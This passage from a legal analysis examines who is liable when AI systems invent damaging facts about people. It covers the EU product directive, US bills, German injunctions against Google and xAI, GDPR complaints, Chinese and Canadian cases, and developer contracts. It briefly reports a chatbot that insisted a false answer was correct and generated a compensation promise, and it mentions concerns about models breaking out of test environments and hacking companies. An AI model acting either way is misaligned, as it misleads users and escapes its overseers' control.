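- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to mental health;
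- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work.

Damage to reputation isn't on the list. The directive's introductory text adds that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Only human beings can claim compensation, which would exclude a company like Wolf River.

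Someone who developed diagnosed depression after a chatbot called them a murderer might still try to claim for the illness, but they would face an obstacle like the one in *Winter*. The new directive's introductory text states that information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The claimant would therefore have to draw Conway's distinction and argue that the defect lay in the chatbot's software, not in the information it gave.

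The new rules apply to products marketed after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so the old ones still cover earlier products. Member states must also pass the directive into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there would mostly have to rely on the old law, because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

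Delay makes little difference to people whom models invent facts about, though. The directive generally doesn't let member states adopt stricter or looser product rules than its own, so a national legislature can't simply add reputation to the list. These people can still use other laws, including defamation and data protection.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would change more for people whom models invent facts about than any other American bill. It would create a federal product-liability claim against developers and define harm to include "financial or reputational injury," so the type of harm would no longer be an obstacle to recovering damages. The bill also treats AI systems as products, and its definition of design covers the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors," so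 a developer couldn't argue that it never designed its model to make things up.

A plaintiff could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. For careless design, the plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, much as under section 2(b). But a court could infer a defect without proof of what it was if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. Plaintiffs would certainly argue that an invented murder conviction is such an incident. Developers would reply that even well-designed models sometimes fabricate, and the result might depend on how rare such errors had become.

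The bill would put most of the liability on developers. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which could affect arbitration clauses like the one in Jeffery Battle's Microsoft account agreement. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law, and states could keep stronger protections.

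The bill's drafting leaves two problems for subjects. First, the section on who may sue lists individuals, classes of individuals and government attorneys, but not companies, even though other sections refer to harm to businesses. Wolf River might need an attorney general to sue over its losses. Second, the claim for an unreasonably dangerous defect would apply even if the developer took "all possible care," which conflicts with *Gertz* when the harm comes from a false statement on a public matter. The bill's finding that it works "without implicating expressive speech" does not resolve that conflict, because courts decide constitutional questions for themselves.

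The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* tracker lists it only as introduced. Like the bill to repeal Section 230, it will lapse when the current Congress ends. Durbin did not run for reelection, so another senator would have to reintroduce it with Hawley.

The draft SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on December 2, 2026, is one of several newer proposals on harm by AI systems more generally. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Someone falsely described by a model is a third party, and developers don't intend fabrications. But it is uncertain whether a false sentence would count as an "action," because the sponsors seem to have had other dangers in mind. In *Jacobs,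 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs referred to models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Like the SAFE AI Act, it seems better suited to a model that deletes someone's files than to one that defames them. Two other drafts would impose a duty of care on AI companies. One, the Trump America AI Act, would cover deployers as well as developers and move the law toward product liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to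 AI Liability* (2026). The other, a draft by Senate negotiators, would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An override could matter if states adopt proposals like the model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-safety advocacy group. That bill would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

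Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in her RISE Act of 2025, which would give developers a conditional shield from liability in return for disclosing how they train and specify their models (VentureBeat, 2025). Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes new statutes of either kind, arguing that general tort law can already deal with AI and that early legislation tends to entrench large companies. His argument is fairly persuasive for physical injuries, since *Garcia* survived a motion to dismiss without any new statute. It is less persuasive for reputational harm, because judges would have to extend existing product law to a kind of loss it has traditionally excluded.

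## Court orders and data-protection claims outside the United States

American defamation suits are mostly about money, and much of the argument is over whether the company was at fault. In Germany, a falsely accused person can ask a court to order the company to stop making the accusation, and the court can do so even if nobody at the company was careless. Individuals can also use European data-protection law, which doesn't require proof that anyone else read the falsehood.

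### The Munich order against Google

Two Munich publishers won the most detailed German ruling so far. One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other is its subsidiary, which publishes under the name GeraMond. On January 20, 2026, a search for the shop's name plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam."

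That Overview and another six days later contained accusations that the publishers set subscription traps, demanded money that customers had already paid, and changed their names to avoid identification. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and didn't mention either publisher.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews were different, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

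On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations (LG München I, 2026). For each breach, the court could fine Google up to €250,000 or order its managers detained. Any fine would go to the state, not the publishers.

The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants in expedited proceedings on less evidence than a full trial requires. It awarded no damages, and the claimants were companies, so it doesn't establish what a person in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position could recover.

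### Why the publishers didn't have to prove fault

The publishers relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which was written to protect property. If a neighbor's drain floods a garden, the owner can demand that the flooding stop, whether or not the neighbor was careless. German courts apply the same rule to reputation, which the law protects as part of a person's "personality right." Companies have a narrower version of that right.

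Fault is irrelevant at this stage because the order only requires the defendant to stop doing something it had no right to do. To get damages under section 823 of the code, however, the claimant has to show that the defendant acted intentionally or negligently. If the defendant breaches the order, a German court can impose the fine only if the defendant was to blame. Google might not have to pay if it made a serious effort to block the accusations and one still got through.

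A court must decide whether the defendant is responsible for the statement, and German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility. A company is directly responsible if its own conduct causes the infringement. It is indirectly responsible if it willingly contributes to someone else's infringement and has the legal power to prevent it. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, treated search engines as indirectly responsible, so they had to act on a linked page only after a specific complaint revealed an obvious violation.

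Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews. It said the complaints hadn't revealed an obvious violation, because it couldn't tell whether the publishers had links to the other companies. But the Munich judges held Google directly responsible, describing the Overview as Google's "own content attributable to it" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, English translation).

One reason was that Google's AI had written new text instead of listing results. It answered the query with a "Yes," organized the accusations under its own headings and advised readers what to do. The judges gave more weight to the fact that the Overviews made claims found on none of the linked pages, such as the connection to the other companies.

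The reasoning about new wording would make Google responsible even for an accurate paraphrase of someone else's accusation, while the reasoning about missing sources covers only what the AI added. The court seems to have banned more than invented claims, since some of the banned claims may have originated in customer reviews. It banned these partly because Google's AI had turned the reviews into new statements. An appeals court that found this too broad could still uphold the ban on the invented connection. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) called the falsehood, but not the theory of liability, "ordinary enough".

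### The hosting exemption and the duty to check

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts, companies that store information for their users, from liability for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they find out. This protection is weaker than Section 230, which generally still protects a service after a complaint. The Munich court held that Google couldn't use the exemption because it was doing more than hosting. Even a host would have had only limited protection against this claim, since the act lets courts order hosts to end an infringement.

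The Federal Court of Justice had ruled that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list, because they have no contact with the people who wrote them and because people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Overviews. Google could compare an Overview with the pages it cited without contacting anybody, and people could find those pages without an Overview.

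The judges left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had already complained. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm over an accusation it never made, so if Google also had no duty to investigate, they would have had nobody to hold responsible.

This argument is strong when an Overview adds something its sources don't contain. But comparing the Overview with its sources wouldn't expose a false accusation that came from one of them. The comparison also wouldn't work for a chatbot that answers without searching, since it cites no pages, though the company behind it could hardly claim to be summarizing other people's pages.

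Google also argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can check the links. The judges rejected this argument, relying on a rule from German press law that protects people from false headlines even if the article corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. They found no hint in these Overviews that the content might be unreliable, and noted that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The court in *Walters* accepted a similar argument from OpenAI, but the editor in that case had seen several specific warnings.

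### Proof, opinion and repetition

German law also helped the publishers by requiring Google to prove that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, a burden most American defendants don't have. Google produced customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders, but the judges held that reviews by unknown users didn't prove the claims.

The publishers lost their challenge to the claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection business. The judges didn't consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the burden stayed with the publishers, whose sworn statement didn't address the claim. The publishers also lost their challenge to a statement that didn't appear in either Overview.

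The judges classed the phrase about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. They banned it anyway because it rested on the false connection to other companies. They also gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing the opinion because an algorithm had produced it and it didn't reflect anyone's convictions. The ruling takes a middle position in the American debate over whether AI output is speech, since Google kept some constitutional protection but less than a human critic would have had.

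Finally, Google argued that the disputed texts no longer appeared. German courts usually presume a risk of repetition until the defendant signs a promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it. Google hadn't signed one and couldn't rule out that its system would generate the accusations again. The variation in AI answers therefore helped the claimants here, although it makes publication harder for American plaintiffs to prove.

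The judges refused to limit the order to Germany because EU countries generally recognize one another's judgments. In the United States, the SPEECH Act of 2010 generally bars courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment that would fail under American free-speech rules. The Act is little help to Google, which has a large business in Europe, but it could protect a small developer with no assets there.

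Google said it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeals ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Other German rulings

The claimant in an order from Aachen was a doctor, so the case is closer to the situation of most people about whom language models invent facts. The doctor had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until June 2026. On August 28, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search, produced for his name and the German word for suspension from duties. It attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor.

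The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reported on October 15 that the Aachen Regional Court had then granted a preliminary injunction, so he had an order less than seven weeks after learning of the answer. By comparison, James Keene first complained to Google in May 2025 and was still amending his complaint in an American court in October 2026. But Keene is seeking damages, which the doctor's injunction doesn't provide.

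xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, lost an earlier case. Grok has its own account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users. In August 2025 it posted a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state money, and included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the parties, whose names the published decision leaves out.

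On September 23, the Hamburg Regional Court banned the claim about Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The court also rejected the idea that readers discount a post because an AI wrote it, since Grok described its own answers as based on facts. The decision is only a few paragraphs long, and the court didn't have to consider a contested defense because xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. The decision is still useful to people whom an AI accuses in public posts, because they can easily show what it wrote and where.

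The main contrary ruling came from Berlin four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company objected to AI summaries that listed cheaper imitations of its brands. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court held that ordinary users recognize such summaries as a new format for search results, and that the search company neither adopts nor controls their content. The published text does not name the search company, but the features it describes are Google's.

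Courts in Berlin and Munich disagree about whose statement an AI summary is, but the cases were otherwise very different. The Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not a false accusation. Under EU law, the trademark claim depended on whether the search company had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the perfume company expressly did not argue that the search company had ignored a complaint. A user may well understand that an AI summary draws on other people's pages and still believe that it reports them accurately. The Berlin reasoning therefore gives a search company little defence when its summary makes an accusation that no page contains.

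*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. The firm warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could encourage companies to block too much. That concern is reasonable for paraphrases but weaker for invented accusations, because blocking those answers removes no true information.

A claimant also has to show that the summary was false. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the suit because the disputed summary was not false.

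### What data-protection law adds

The Munich publishers couldn't use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it protects only human beings. It also applies in Norway, where Holmen lives. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to have personal data erased on certain grounds, including unlawful processing. A company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can go to court or complain to a national regulator, which can order a correction and impose a fine.

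These rights cover much more than defamation law does, including errors that damage nobody's reputation, such as a wrong date of birth. Holmen also doesn't have to show that anyone else received the murder story. But the right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information, and what counts as accurate depends partly on why the company processes the data. For example, a novel written with a chatbot needn't describe anyone accurately, but a developer would struggle to use that argument about the answer to a direct question such as "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?"

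The hosting exemption is also less useful against a GDPR claim. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian website that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The EU's Court of Justice held that the website's operator couldn't use the exemption to avoid its data-protection duties. A developer whose own model wrote the falsehood has an even weaker case for the exemption than a company displaying a stranger's advertisement.

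A person can sue for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for financial loss or distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the person must have suffered actual damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The company can escape liability by proving that it wasn't responsible for the event that caused the damage. This is much better for the claimant than American law, which requires the plaintiff to prove fault.

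### The noyb complaints and the regulators

noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy with the Austrian regulator in April 2024. It represented an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person, but that would also have blocked accurate information about them.

The Norwegian complaint for Holmen followed in March 2025. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to consider a fine. ChatGPT had stopped producing the murder story by then, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the system. That is hard to prove or disprove, because the model may never have contained the story in a form an engineer could find.

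Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision on whether OpenAI violated the accuracy principle. The closest thing to an official position is a 2024 report by a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The task force said warnings about unreliable output were helpful but didn't satisfy the principle on their own. This counts against companies that rely on disclaimers, but the report doesn't bind courts.

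Italy's regulator has taken the strongest action. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers about people, and told OpenAI to let people have inaccurate data corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure but said it couldn't yet correct errors. In December 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million, but the fine offered little guidance on false statements about individuals because it mainly concerned the legal basis for training on personal data, transparency, a data breach and age checks. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

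### Why a model is harder to correct than a database

A bank employee can correct a wrong date of birth in a database by changing one entry, and every later search will return the right date. A language model has no such entry to correct, because its training produces billions of numbers that jointly affect every answer, and none of them alone contains the claim that Holmen has a conviction.

A model may produce a false statement about someone even when its training data about that person is accurate. For example, it could combine two accurate articles about a man in Trondheim with thousands about crimes and produce a murder story. Deleting the two articles wouldn't remove an error, since they contained none, and could make matters worse by removing accurate information about him. Giving the model more information might help, but a private person may not want a developer to collect it.

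Developers can train the model further on correct answers, which can make a false answer less likely but doesn't reliably remove it. Suppose a false accusation appears in 5% of answers about someone, and further training reduces this to 0.1%. If users ask about the person 10,000 times, the model will still make the accusation about 10 times. A regulator would have to decide whether the training counts as taking every reasonable step, or whether the developer must also block the remaining false answers.

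Regulators also disagree about what a person can ask the company to correct. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so the rights to correction and erasure apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board said that December that whether a model contains personal data depends on the case. For Holmen, this affects whether OpenAI has to change the model or only has to keep the false story from reaching users.

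### A fault standard in China and a discontinued suit in Canada

The Hangzhou Internet Court took an approach closer to American negligence law in a case that became public in January 2026. A user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the information was correct, then generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

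The court held that the chatbot couldn't make a binding promise for the company. It also declined to apply strict product liability to the service and instead applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code. The company had to block content that the law prohibits, warn users clearly about errors and take customary technical steps to improve accuracy, but it didn't have to guarantee that every answer was correct. The court rejected Liang's claim because it found that the company had taken adequate precautions and that he hadn't proved a loss.

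Liang was a user who received a wrong answer about a university, so the ruling doesn't settle what a Chinese court would do for someone a chatbot falsely said had a conviction. The Hangzhou court treated the company's warnings and technical measures as a defense to liability, but such precautions couldn't have prevented an order to stop in Munich.

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia, Canada, canceled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender, apparently because of a mix-up with another man. The cancellation gave MacIsaac unusually direct evidence of harm. The First Nation later apologized.

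Canadian defamation law would also have helped him. A plaintiff generally has to show that the words were defamatory, were about the plaintiff and reached another person. Courts then presume that the words were false and caused harm, and the defendant has to prove truth or another defense. Google could have argued that it hadn't published the Overview, but that argument would have been weak. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that merely linking to a defamatory page isn't publication, whereas Google's own system wrote the Overview.

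MacIsaac reportedly discontinued his suit in August 2026, so no court will decide these points in his case. The discontinuance isn't a ruling for either side, and it doesn't by itself show whether the parties settled.

| Route | What the subject must show | What the subject can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| German order to stop | An unlawful statement about the subject, the company's responsibility for it and a risk of repetition; no proof of fault | An injunction, with fines payable to the state for later breaches |
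| German damages | An unlawful statement, intention or negligence, and resulting harm | Money |
| GDPR complaint to a regulator | Inaccurate personal data about a human being; no need for another reader or a damaged reputation | An order to correct or erase the data, and possibly a fine payable to the state |
| GDPR suit for compensation | A breach that caused financial loss or distress; the company must prove that it wasn't responsible | Money |
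| Chinese claim under the Hangzhou standard | Fault, harm and a causal link between them | Money |
| Canadian defamation suit | Defamatory words about the subject that reached another person; courts presume falsity and harm | Money, and sometimes an injunction |

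## Businesses and users who pass the output on, and how contracts and insurance move the cost

Most of the suits so far are against the company whose AI system wrote the false statement. But an accusation in a single chatbot answer may do little damage until the reader publishes it, posts it online or forwards it to a hiring manager. The person accused can sue that reader too, or a business that put the chatbot on its website. Contracts and insurance policies then largely determine who ends up paying.

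### When repeating a statement counts as making it

Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it first. Without the rule, anyone could safely spread a false accusation by attributing it to someone else. So posting "ChatGPT says this dentist has a fraud conviction" carries much the same risk as posting the accusation alone, even though it accurately reports what the chatbot produced.

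In the United States, the subject still has to prove that the person who repeated the statement was at fault. A newspaper that printed the model's answer about the dentist had plenty of time to check it, even though the developer might have had no warning that the answer was wrong. The developer can also be liable for the damage the newspaper does if the developer could have foreseen the repetition, which shouldn't be hard to show for a product with a button for sharing answers. But Haynes Boone lists repetition by others among the questions *Walters* left open, because the editor in that case published nothing.

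The law firm gives the example of a reporter who asks a chatbot about a well-known college football player's life off the field. The chatbot answers that he was arrested for drunk driving and credibly accused of cheating in high school. Both claims are true of a different player with the same name. The reporter prints them without checking, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company.

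If the player is a private figure, he has to prove only negligence, and the reporter would probably lose, because chatbots are known to merge people with similar names and an arrest record with a date of birth would have exposed the mistake. But a player this prominent may well be a public figure, and he would then have to prove that the reporter seriously doubted the claims. A chatbot's answer without a source could help him do that, because it is a lot like one of the Supreme Court's examples of recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a story based entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call.

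Newspapers also have a defense for stories they reprint from a reputable news agency, if they had no reason to doubt them. A chatbot is unlikely to qualify as a reputable agency, since its developer warns people to check its answers. The defense could still help a newspaper that bought an article from an established syndicate without knowing that the writer had used a chatbot.

### What counts as checking

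No American court appears to have set a standard of care for people who repeat a chatbot's answers. The ordinary test is what a reasonable person would have done, given how serious the accusation was and how easily they could have checked it. For an accusation of crime, that probably means opening the cited source and confirming that it describes the same person, by matching a date of birth or middle name as well as the surname. It probably also means comparing the chatbot's wording with the source's, because a report of an arrest doesn't support a claim about a conviction. A journalist would normally also ask the subject for comment. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure adds very little, because the second answer comes from the same model.

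An employer has less time for each applicant but could do more harm by misjudging one. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about an applicant, it invents a theft conviction, and the recruiter emails the claim to the hiring manager. Defamation law gives the applicant only weak protection against that email. Some states don't count messages within a company as publication, and many protect good-faith messages between people with a shared business interest unless the sender knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If the recruiter rejects the applicant without telling anyone why, the recruiter hasn't repeated the accusation.

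The Fair Credit Reporting Act may protect job applicants better. An employer that gets a background report from a reporting agency must give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. The law is unsettled on whether a general chatbot's developer could count as a reporting agency. A company that used a language model to write and sell reports on job applicants would be much more likely to count as one.

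OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using output about a person to make employment, credit or housing decisions about them. A job applicant can't enforce that term against a recruiter, because she isn't a party to the contract. But her lawyer could use it to show that the recruiter had been warned in writing.

A private person who posts a chatbot's answer online could claim Section 230 immunity as a user. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the immunity to a woman who had reposted someone else's article.

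But a federal appeals court held in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) that the immunity applies only if a reasonable person would have thought the author provided the material for publication online. A chatbot's answer to a private question may not meet that test. The immunity also wouldn't cover anything the user added, such as a sentence assuring readers that the accusation was true.

### When a business answers for its own chatbot

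A deployer can be responsible for a chatbot's answer without repeating it, because the answer appears on the deployer's own website. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page where the airline stated that it wouldn't consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630 and applied within the week. Air Canada refused the reduction, even though one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

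Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

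*Moffatt* is weak authority on who is liable when a language model makes something up, though people often cite it as if it settled the question. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, and provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation also took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

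Moffatt's claim was also for negligent misrepresentation rather than defamation. It required a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, and a loss caused by relying on it. The duty came from the relationship between a company and its customer. Suppose the chatbot on a home-repair marketplace falsely tells a homeowner that a roofer has a fraud conviction, and she hires a more expensive one. She could bring a claim like Moffatt's for the difference in price. The roofer she rejected would have to sue for defamation instead, because he didn't rely on the chatbot's statement and may never have dealt with the marketplace.

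The tribunal's reasoning about the website would still help him, because it undermines any argument that the chatbot, rather than the marketplace, made the accusation. In the United States he would also have to prove fault, which is sometimes easier against a deployer than against a developer. A general-purpose chatbot has to answer questions about people, but an airline's chatbot doesn't need to discuss anyone's criminal record. If the business could easily have blocked such questions and didn't, a jury might well find it negligent.

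### Dave Fanning and the automated news page

The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning is suing Microsoft for harming his reputation by passing on a false story. On October 11, 2023, Microsoft's news site MSN carried an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct," with a photograph of Fanning. The person facing trial was another broadcaster, whom the court later acquitted.

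The article came from BNN, a Hong Kong news network. RTÉ reported that BNN had published it with Fanning's picture the same day. His lawyers believed that an AI program for collecting news stories had malfunctioned. MediaPost's *AI Garages*, citing *The New York Times*, reported that a chatbot had paraphrased another outlet's article. Neither account identifies the system that chose the photograph, so the case is better evidence about businesses that republish automatically than about how models invent facts.

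A wrong photograph can be defamatory even if the text beside it is true. In a case Browning describes, an Arkansas newspaper reported the indictment of a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a picture of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. In 1997, the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh.

Fanning's difficulty is finding a defendant who will have to pay. In January 2024 the Irish High Court let him serve his claim on BNN in Hong Kong, according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024). BNN went offline that April. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary accepted that it was the company responsible for articles available to users in Ireland, but claimed EU law's protection for intermediaries, an earlier version of the hosting exemption that Google failed to get in Munich.

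Microsoft has a better argument than Google did, because BNN supplied the article and MSN apparently passed it on. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a platform doesn't lose the exemption merely because its software indexes and recommends what other people upload. Microsoft removed the article the day after it appeared, once Fanning's solicitor complained. Fanning could best respond that Microsoft selected articles for its own news page and was therefore more like an editor than a host. His barrister told the judge that the court needed to know who writes and selects MSN's content. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on that question.

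### What the developers' contracts cover

A business that has to pay for a chatbot's false statement will try to recover the money from the developer. It would rely mainly on an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's legal losses.

Under OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI and the customer indemnify each other, but very unequally. OpenAI promises to cover claims that its services infringe intellectual property rights, which the agreement defines as patents, copyrights, trademarks and similar rights. The customer promises to cover claims related to its own applications or to "Customer Content," a term that includes the model's output. If the model writes a false accusation for a customer and the person accused sues OpenAI, the customer has therefore agreed to cover the claim.

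A separate document, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), extends OpenAI's promise to intellectual property claims over output but doesn't mention defamation. The copyright protection doesn't apply if the customer ignored citation or safety features, or should have known that the output was infringing. OpenAI's revised main agreement took effect in January 2026, and the contract tracker ConductAtlas says OpenAI's business terms still place the cost of third-party claims on users.

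The customer also accepts sole responsibility for evaluating the accuracy of output. OpenAI doesn't warrant that output is accurate, and the agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or the indemnities. A customer's promise to cover a defamation claim against OpenAI therefore has no limit, but the limit usually applies to the customer's own claim against OpenAI over an ordinary error.

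Anthropic's business terms similarly protect customers against claims that the service or its output violates a third party's intellectual property rights, according to a passage ConductAtlas quotes from a version updated in May 2026. Neither company's indemnity appears to cover defamation. Copyright claims are probably easier for developers to cover, because they chose the training data and can add filters for copied text. Whether an accusation is false depends on facts about the accused person that developers may not know.

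Individual users get less protection. OpenAI's consumer terms warn that output may be inaccurate and require users to evaluate it before sharing it. They limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 also warned about inaccurate output and set the limit at $100 or six months' fees. Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes the company, or anyone else, to liability or reputational harm. A user who spread a false accusation from Claude could therefore breach the contract and also be liable to the person accused.

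None of these terms reduces what a developer owes a subject who never agreed to them. The roofer in the earlier example could sue the developer for his full loss, regardless of any liability limit the marketplace had accepted. The warnings can still affect his case, since a court may consider them when deciding what the reader would have believed, as the judge did in *Walters*. Many subjects, however, have agreed to a developer's terms because they use its products themselves.

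### How Battle's own account kept him out of court

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer, had a good claim that Microsoft ignored his complaints after Bing merged his biography with that of a man convicted of a terrorism offense. By his account, he reported the false summary through Bing's form and received a case number. The summary sometimes disappeared but came back with different links. On June 23, 2023, a lawyer sent Microsoft a demand on his behalf with a July 3 deadline. Battle sued on July 7, representing himself and asking for $25 million plus punitive damages. He claimed product liability as well as libel and negligence, so the case might have produced early rulings on several unsettled questions.

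In *Jeffery Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), Microsoft asked the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. The company's services agreement required American users to arbitrate any dispute "concerning the Services," whatever the legal theory. Those services included Bing and the chatbot Copilot. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby of the US District Court for the District of Maryland granted the request in October 2024 and paused the suit.

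Battle objected that Microsoft had introduced new arbitration terms after he sued. He did accept an update in October 2023, three months after filing, by clicking a button labeled "Next." But the August 2022 version already contained essentially the same clause, and Griggsby found no evidence of deception.

The weakest part of the ruling is the finding that Battle's claims arose from his own use of Bing and Copilot. If other people read the summary and thought less of him, the damage came from their searches, and he would have had the same claim if he had never opened an account. A lawyer could have argued that a contract about using a service doesn't cover an injury that someone who never used it could have suffered. But Griggsby noted that Battle hadn't substantively answered Microsoft's arguments, and the clause was very broad. Another court might interpret a similar clause more narrowly.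 Disney was widely criticized in 2024 for trying to use the terms of a Disney+ trial to force a widower's wrongful-death suit into arbitration, and it withdrew the request before a judge ruled.

An arbitrator can award Battle the same damages as a court and can order Microsoft to act for his benefit. But the contract forbids orders that would affect people who aren't parties to the dispute, and Microsoft might argue that changing everyone's search results would do that. The result also won't set a precedent for other subjects. When Haynes Boone wrote about the case in 2025, the court's docket didn't show whether the arbitration had finished.

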